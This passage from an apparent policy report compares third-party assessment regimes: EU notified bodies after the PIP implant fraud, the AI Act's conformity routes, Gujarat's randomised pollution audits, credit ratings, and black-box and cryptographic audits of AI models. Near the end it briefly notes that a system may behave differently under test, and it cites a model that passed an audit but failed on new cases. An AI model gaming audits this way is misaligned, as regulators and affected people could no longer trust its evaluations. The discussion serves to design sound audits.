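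Before the EU ruling, every German court that had considered whether TÜV was liable had found that it was not, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In France, the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. A certifier can be both deceived and negligent. Liability that varies by country and takes more than ten years to establish gives certifiers only a weak incentive to audit carefully.

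### Reforms after the scandal

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device rules with Regulation (EU) 2017/745. It required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or material from the production line. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so the rule would have guaranteed at least one surprise visit. For the highest risk class, notified bodies also had to test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities a manufacturer bought with the number of devices it made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

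The regulation also tried to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients. A lead auditor generally could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. But manufacturers still chose and paid their notified bodies. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the notified bodies' stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessment

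The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses the same system of standards, CE marks and notified bodies. Its main requirements for high-risk systems cover data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The provider has to show that the system complies. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which in this report's terms is usually the vendor.

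Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses the system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, maps the article's procedures. The table combines the main routes with the changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
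| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Systems for other listed uses, including credit scoring, hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |
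| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since the 2026 changes, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act; sector rules are to include similar requirements |

Under the AI Act, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the Act therefore overlooks risks specific to AI. If a product is considered harmless enough under that law for the manufacturer to assess alone, its AI component will usually fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, however unpredictable the component is.

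High-risk products do not always need an outside assessment. If the law covering a product lets its manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

### Standards, notified bodies and the new dates

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards that cover those requirements and are listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following these standards makes compliance easier to prove and, for biometric systems, can remove the need for a notified body.

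The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems, while the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the published standard covers how a company manages its work, not how accurate its models are.

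Notified bodies are also at an early stage. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had temporary Dutch accreditation to assess biometric systems, and DEKRA, a German testing company, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. A national authority must also notify an accredited company before the company can issue certificates. It is unclear how many companies had completed both steps by December 2026. To avoid a shortage, the 2026 changes let notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI in those products if the bodies have already passed certain checks. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

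The EU postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards and the slow start of national authorities. The rules now apply to biometrics, credit scoring, hiring and the other listed uses from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027.

Many systems will have longer to comply, because the rules don't cover a system already on the market when they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A vendor could launch a credit score in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. If the vendor retrained the score every month, it might have to argue about which changes were significant.

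### How much of the implant problem the Act addresses

The Act gives notified bodies more access than TÜV used. A body that assesses a biometric system must examine the provider's quality system and the system's technical documentation. It can see the training and testing data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. Most of these powers also cover AI in products, where the 2026 changes added an assessment of the provider's quality system.

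The AI Act's rules on later checks are weaker. They require a notified body to audit the provider periodically, but they don't require unannounced visits. Makers of AI medical devices would still face surprise visits under the device rules, but providers of biometric systems would not.

Software is also easier to replace than gel. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but the notified body depends mainly on the provider to report the change. PIP's accounts showed a drop in purchases when it changed gels, but a vendor that replaces its model after the assessment may leave no such trace. The notified body could check for a replacement by running the same test cases on the system it assessed and on the one a customer is using.

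Reports of problems may again fail to reach the notified body. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the body that issued the certificate.

The provider also normally chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did. One exception is for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, including biometric systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of these systems and assigns it to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the Commission can dismiss the body immediately if it does the work badly.

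The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless their government assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. This insurance would help injured people only if national law let them claim against the notified body. If a provider assesses its own system and then goes bankrupt, they have no certifier to sue.

### A bank buys a credit score

Suppose a Canadian vendor puts a credit score on sale in the EU in 2028, and a bank in Spain buys it. The AI Act covers any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, even one based elsewhere, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The vendor prepares the technical documentation, checks the score against the requirements, signs a declaration that the score complies and adds the CE mark.

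Nobody independent has to examine the score, though the bank may assume somebody has, especially if it knows the mark from medical devices. The signed declaration is the vendor's own attestation, much like the one in the NAIC's proposed registry for vendors, but it covers a specific system and is backed by a documented assessment. The vendor could hire a private auditor, but it couldn't get a notified body's certificate under the Act, because the official list of systems that notified bodies can be designated to assess covers only biometrics and regulated products.

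The bank must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the score, arrange human oversight and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the score. The vendor's instructions must describe the score's accuracy and known limitations, so the bank should learn more than many American buyers do. However, the bank still has no right under the Act to see the code or training data.

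The vendor may depend on another company, for example one that supplies a model for estimating applicants' income. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the 2026 changes, breaching this duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. US insurers, by contrast, often have to bargain for such terms.

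If the bank instead adapts a general chatbot to score loan applicants, it becomes the provider and has to do the assessment itself. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Developers can easily add such a statement to their terms, and a bank that ignored it would have much less information with which to prove compliance.

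The main outside check on the purchased score is the public authority, normally the national financial supervisor for systems that banks use in lending. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the vendor must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority's work requires. The authority can also demand the source code if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that other tests and documents are not enough. It must keep trade secrets confidential.

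These powers go well beyond those of an American insurance department, which often has to question a vendor through its customers. But the authority does not have to examine any score before it goes on sale. Vendors have a reason to test carefully if an authority with enough statisticians inspects a few scores each year. But if the authority waits for complaints, a faulty score could stay in use for years, because a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that the model was at fault.

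The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to credit scoring and the other listed uses without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object. Lawmakers limited the requirement at first partly because certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks of this kind. An audit of only procedures and documents, like TÜV's, would add little to what a bank can learn by comparing predicted and actual defaults. A notified body that tested the model and its training data could look into whether the score wrongly rejects people who would have repaid, which the bank's own loan records can't show.

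## Who chooses and pays the assessor: pollution audits in India and credit ratings

Europe's notified bodies, New York's bias auditors and the certifiers of management systems usually work for the companies they assess. It is hard to tell from a single failure how much this matters, because TÜV Rheinland might have missed the unapproved gel even if a government had hired it. A better test is to change who hires and pays the assessors and then check how accurate their reports are, as four economists did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

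### Auditors hired by the polluters

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were that the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

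Judging by audit prices, the safeguards didn't seem to be working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the system for some plants. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

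- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

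Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of this limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered under the limit, so the auditors were almost certainly making numbers up.

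The table covers all the pollutants. The first three rows come from the researchers' estimates, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
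| Share of violations that auditors passed | at least 65% | at least 14% |
| Share of passes that were genuine | at most 66% | at most 92% |

The last two rows are marked "at least" and "at most" because auditors may also have reported some clean readings as violations, which would make their reports less informative. At best, the old auditors were about as useful as the lax auditor in the opening section's Bayes example, and the new ones were nearly as useful as the strict one.

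The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely under the new rules to report that a reading complied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28% cut. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate partly reflects extreme readings at a few plants under the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard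 deviations.

More accurate audits reduced pollution only at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was likely to act on them, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

### Which of the four changes worked?

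The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they considered the sample too small to test each one separately. The random comparison therefore can't show how much each change contributed. It also can't separate the effect of who paid the auditor from the effect of how much the auditor was paid, because the fee nearly doubled when the central fund took over payment.

There is weaker evidence about two parts of the new rules, pay for accuracy and the colleges' checks. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Some other change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump, but none is obvious. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because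 they realised that the checks could happen there too.

The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. If it had only assigned auditors at random, a fee below the cost of sampling would still have given them a reason to invent numbers. If it had only added repeat checks, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

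Checking one reading in five is enough to catch habitual cheating. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that all ten escape is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$$

A single mismatch proves little, though, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on the average difference across nine pollutants.

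### From experiment to national rules

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, describes the adoption as a success in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. But J-PAL's case study gives no figures on false reports since 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

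The blogger gulzar05 (2015) argued that anyone could have predicted the experiment's finding that independent auditors would be more honest. He also thought the old system was an unfairly weak comparison, since some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. He credited the study with overcoming resistance inside the regulator. The size of the result was not predictable, although its direction was. The old system was also ordinary. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly, although Florida's review of hurricane models comes close to being an exception.

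India's national government followed in August 2025 with rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. Under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme, but the council's undated page, *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, says that application forms for auditors are still to come. A critique in Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

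### How credit ratings entered the rules

Financial regulators have relied on paid assessors for much longer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion, usually a letter grade from AAA down to D, of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers had to hold, meaning their own money available to absorb losses. Bank and insurance regulators also came to use ratings in their capital rules, so a higher rating let a firm hold less capital against the same bond.

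Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. An issuer can ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the one that offers the highest.

Letting issuers choose the highest rating inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the scale, such as from A to A−). The highest of the three ratings will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. Assigning one agency at random would remove this bias, but paying the agencies from a common fund would not if issuers could still choose among them.

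Commercial pressure also appears to affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

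The worst failure came in 2007 and 2008. Agencies had given top grades to securities built from risky home loans, and banks could hold little capital against them. As borrowers defaulted, the agencies downgraded these securities in large numbers. About 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Payment by issuers was not the only cause. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency paid by a regulator could have made the same mistake.

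### What section 939A removed

In 2010, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to find every rule that used credit ratings to judge creditworthiness, remove the reference and substitute their own standard. Bank regulators redefined an investment-grade bond as one whose issuer has adequate capacity to repay, and left banks to decide which bonds qualify. For securities backed by pools of loans, they replaced ratings with a formula for calculating how much capital banks must hold.

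Section 939A ended regulators' formal reliance on ratings, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies, and investors still use the ratings. The change also moved some judgements to the banks, which have an incentive to be optimistic about bonds they want to hold. A regulator that stopped accepting outside audits of AI models would face a similar problem if it relied on the deployer's opinion instead.

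Congress also considered changing who chooses the agency. The Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate new structured securities. The final Act instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the scheme.

### Insurance regulators challenge ratings that look too high

Section 939A covers only federal agencies, so state insurance regulators could go on using ratings. In most cases the NAIC translates an agency's rating directly into its own grade, called a designation, which determines how much capital the insurer must hold. Any agency registered with the SEC can apply to have its ratings accepted, and NAIC staff acknowledge that there are no other criteria. As a result, regulators rely on the agencies "with no oversight", according to *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough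 Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026). NAIC minutes (2026) record that nobody formally checks whether one agency's A rating means the same as another's.

The question has become more urgent as insurers buy more private loans. Many of these loans have private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors, so outsiders can't compare them with other opinions. Privately rated securities made up 42% of the 19,443 securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% of 15,549 the year before, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). The association, citing the SEC, says small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use. Privately rated securities rose from 2.5% of insurers' assets in 2020 to about 4.1% in 2023 (ThinkAdvisor's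 *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024)).

NAIC staff suspect that some of these ratings are too generous. Charles Therriault, director of the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office, said in 2023 that competing agencies often gave the same security materially different ratings, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Fume at Proposal That May Crimp Private Investments* (2023). An NAIC paper looked at 109 securities that had moved to private ratings and found that nearly all had a higher grade than the office had given them, by 2.74 notches on average. The gap was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. The agencies have since argued publicly over this evidence, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The paper compares private ratings only with the NAIC's own grades, so some of the gap could come from excessive caution at the NAIC. The sample was also small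 and probably unrepresentative, since issuers have more reason to seek a private rating when they dislike the NAIC's grade.

The NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge individual ratings in November 2024. To see how it works, suppose an insurer holds a $100 million private loan rated BBB−. The insurer has to hold $2 million of capital against it but would need $6 million if the rating were three notches lower. (The capital figures are only for illustration.)

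If NAIC staff think the rating is unreasonable, a committee of specialists at the valuation office decides whether to open a review. The insurer then has 45 days to send information about the loan, and can get a 45-day extension. The office does its own analysis and discusses it with the insurer, who can bring in the issuer and the rating agency. If the office's grade is at least three notches lower than the agency's, the office can ask a group of state regulators to reject the rating. The insurer and the agency can argue their case before the group votes in private. If the group rejects the rating, the office's own grade applies, unless the loan has an acceptable rating from another agency.

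These steps protect insurers from a hasty or biased decision by the office, but they limit how much rating inflation the office can correct. A rating 2.74 notches too high, the average gap in the NAIC's paper, would remain in place. An insurer with a second generous rating might also keep most of the benefit after losing the first. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in the most egregious cases, and describe the wider policy as a move from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance".

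Insurers had objected to the power from the start. Marc Perlman of the NAIC's staff had argued that the idea was less radical than it sounded, because regulators had once routinely used such discretion (NAIC (2023)). An NAIC committee approved it in August 2024 and planned for it to begin in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities*, but the NAIC had to build the necessary technology first. In August 2026 the NAIC announced that the basic system was working, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). It is unclear whether regulators have rejected a rating since then.

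A data breach that summer showed how much the NAIC still depends on the agencies. In June an intruder gained access to some of the NAIC's data, including data from rating agencies. Some agencies stopped sending their ratings, and from June 18 the NAIC suspended all designations based on ratings. The data feeds were back by August 6, but Therriault expected the backlog to last until near the end of the year.

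Regulators have also kept using ratings they had planned to replace. In 2023 the NAIC decided that its own staff would model collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans. It postponed the change several times. The American Academy of Actuaries then studied the NAIC's model and recommended keeping the agencies' ratings, with new capital requirements. NAIC committees adopted the recommendation in June and July 2026.

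### Checking the agencies as well as the ratings

A rating agency can be slightly too generous about hundreds of bonds without being egregiously wrong about any of them. The NAIC's proposal to test whole agencies would address this problem, which its power over single ratings does not. The working group sent the draft back for revision in August 2026.

Fitch, one of the largest agencies, wants the NAIC to judge agencies by results. It pointed to bank supervisors in the EU and Britain, who take each grade an agency gives and compare the share of borrowers that default within three years with a benchmark. KBRA, a smaller agency, told the NAIC to focus on how agencies govern and explain their work, and not to treat a different opinion as a fault.

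An agency shouldn't have to agree with its competitors, and comparing ratings with defaults would catch an error that they all share. But defaults take years and are rare among highly rated bonds. If an agency has 300 private ratings in a grade where 1% of borrowers should default within three years, the expected number of defaults is three. If its ratings were too generous and the true rate was 2%, the expected number would be six, but an accurate agency would also see six or more about one time in twelve. Regulators would therefore need evidence from many ratings or many years, and a second opinion on a random sample of ratings would warn them earlier.

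### Does conflicted payment make an assessment worthless?

Someone who distrusts all assessors paid by the companies they assess could argue as follows:

1. The company chooses and pays the assessor.
2. An assessor that reports faults will lose business.
3. Nothing else makes leniency more costly than honesty.
4. Assessors will therefore pass unsound products about as often as sound ones.
5. A pass is then no evidence that a product is sound.

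In most audit markets, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. Defenders of this system usually argue that companies won't always prefer lenient assessors, because if buyers value a reputation for strictness, a company with a good product will pay extra for a strict assessor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. But those higher prices didn't prevent widespread false reporting, and the few large credit rating agencies inflated ratings before 2007 despite having decades of reputation to lose. Reputation works best when customers can see mistakes quickly and want the truth. An AI vendor that needs a report only to satisfy its customers' regulators may prefer a lenient auditor.

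One reply to the third premise is that fear of a lawsuit may keep an assessor honest. But the penalty can come too late to affect the assessor's decisions, as in TÜV's case. The rating agency S&P did not settle claims over ratings it had issued before the financial crisis until 2015, when it paid $1.375 billion.

Repeat checks answer that premise better because they can expose a false report within days, without a victim having to discover the harm. In Gujarat, a plant's reading had on average at most a one-in-five chance of being checked again, yet false reports fell by about 80% when the checks were combined with the other reforms.

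Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth may be too strong. Issuers also pay for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and for decades companies with lower ratings have defaulted more often than those with higher ones. Investors can check these ratings against published accounts and a long record of defaults, which they couldn't do for new kinds of mortgage security. The old Gujarat audits come closer to supporting the argument. A pass raised the chance that a reading really complied from 56% to at most 66%, and may not have raised it at all if auditors invented their numbers without regard to the truth. Having the assessed party pay can therefore make an assessment nearly useless, but the damage depends heavily on whether anyone can see the errors.

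### Training, familiarity and the cost of a second look

Payment is one of several influences on what an assessor reports. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. The study had no repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, so it couldn't establish that a shorter list of violations meant a worse audit. The results still suggest that a regulator who changed only the source of payment would leave other causes of weak audits in place.

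The finding about repeat visits is harder to apply to complex products, because a new auditor may be more willing to criticise but needs time to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn, as in financial auditing. For an AI model, a regulator could keep the same audit firm for several years but change the individual auditors, much as Europe now limits how long a lead auditor can work with one maker of medical devices.

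Suppose a state wants audits of 20 pricing models and each audit costs $40,000. It could charge each vendor $48,000, or 20% more than the audit costs, and assign accredited auditors at random. The extra $160,000 would pay for second audits of four models, also chosen at random. The hard part would be making the second audit comparable with the first. Gujarat's engineers could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, but a vendor may have retrained its model since the first audit, and two honest auditors may define fairness differently. The state would have to require vendors to keep the audited version and its test data, and it would have to tell both auditors exactly what to measure.

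## Testing outputs and cryptographic proof: checking a model that stays secret

If a vendor won't hand over its model, an auditor assigned by the regulator can still send the model test cases and examine its outputs. Newer cryptographic methods let the vendor prove what its model did while keeping the model secret.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a vendor sells health insurers a model that reads a claim and returns "approve" or "deny". An auditor with black-box access writes claims that the policy clearly covers, submits them and counts each denial as a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

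$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. After 30,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

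Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many people the model affects. If insurers use it for 2 million such claims a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 20,000 wrongful denials, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 200.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real claims. If 2% of claims involve rare diseases, a random sample of 300 will contain about six, and six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on such claims. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and 300 claims written from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten tests. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

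The model must also stay the same. If the auditor finishes 30,000 tests in March and the vendor updates the model in April, the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the March version. The auditor can submit the same claims to the new version and, if 600 outputs change, review only those 600. But a vendor that runs the model on its own servers has now seen all 30,000 claims and could tune the next version to them, so the auditor should replace some each time.

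### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor can test whether an applicant's address affects a decision by submitting each case twice and changing only the address. For example, the auditor could write 1,000 claims and submit each one first with an address in neighbourhood A, then with an address in neighbourhood B.

| | Approved from B | Denied from B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 755 | 45 |
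| Denied from A | 15 | 185 |

The model approves 800 claims from A and 770 from B. If the auditor had written 1,000 different claims for each neighbourhood, a gap of that size could easily have been chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when the claims are paired. The address made no difference in 940 pairs, and 45 of the other 60 favoured A. If neither neighbourhood had an advantage, about 30 of the 60 would have favoured A, give or take four. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, each of the 60 pairs also proves that the address alone changed a decision.

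Paired tests measure only the effect of the attribute the auditor changes, while the impact ratio compares groups' selection rates whatever the cause of the difference. A model that ignores sex might still reject more women because it penalises part-time work. Pairs that differ only in sex would not reveal this, so the auditor would have to think of testing part-time work separately. Many models never receive an applicant's race, so the auditor has to change something that suggests it, such as a name.

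### The argument over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, and even then it gives an upper limit only for the average failure rate. Suppose the claims model denies every claim that carries a certain clinic code, and the code appears on one claim in 100,000. There is about a three-in-four chance that 30,000 random tests would include no claims with that code.

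The paper compares black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access lets an auditor study and retrain the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training). "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. With black-box tests, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's internal state holds no trace of whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence. Access to the training data helps too, since an auditor who saw few cases of rare diseases in it would know to test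 the model on them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access, but treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box tests give concrete evidence about the actual system, work regardless of what is inside it, and carry less risk than deeper access. It adds that AI suits such tests because auditors can easily query it many times. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

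The right level of access depends on the regulator's question. A large random sample of test claims is a good way to measure how often the claims model makes mistakes. Reading the weights would be a poor substitute because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet analyse large models thoroughly. Deeper access is more useful for finding rare faults, tracing a fault to its cause, and examining systems that people will deliberately try to trick.

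Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators work directly with a model's weights for high-stakes tests, but usually only those with close ties to the developer can do so. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the auditor's analyses remotely without letting the auditor copy the weights, or could host auditors in a secure room on its premises. Florida's inspectors similarly examine hurricane models at the vendor's site.

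### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

Cryptography offers another way to check a secret model. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An audit that uses such proofs has four steps:

1. The vendor commits to a fixed model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the vendor can't later find different weights that match it.
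2. The auditor names a test, such as 1,000 claims and a rule for scoring the outputs.
3. The vendor runs the test and returns the result, say 964 correct, with a proof that the committed model produced it.
4. The auditor, or anyone else, checks the proof against the fingerprint.

To make the proof, the vendor's software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations. The checker tests these at random points instead of repeating the calculation. One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round the checker sends a random number, and the vendor must reply with a short formula that fits its earlier replies. If the vendor's total is false, its chance of surviving every round is at most

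$$\frac{n\,d}{|F|}$$

where *d* is the highest power in the formulas and $|F|$ is how many random numbers the checker can choose from. With 30 rounds, squares as the highest power and $2^{124}$ possible numbers, the chance is less than 1 in $10^{35}$. In practice, a fixed mathematical function usually generates the random numbers from the vendor's own messages, so that anyone can check the finished proof later.

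*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The vendor first proves that it trained the committed model on a committed dataset, then proves the result of whatever test a user names. One test estimated how highly a film recommender ranked an item, to check whether the company was hiding it. An estimate to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one to within 1 percentage point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59.

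Other audits cost more. Checking a set of flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. Measuring how a change in the recommender's inputs or settings would affect its recommendations required proving its training twice, which cost $8,456. The system also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against tampering with the training data.

The vendor has to commit to a model before it sees the test cases, or it could build one to suit them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this risk with a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new cases of the same kind. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the auditor sets the scoring rule and the passing range, the vendor commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses the cases. The auditor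 needs new cases for each audit, which may be expensive if doctors have to decide the right answer for each one.

### What a proof costs

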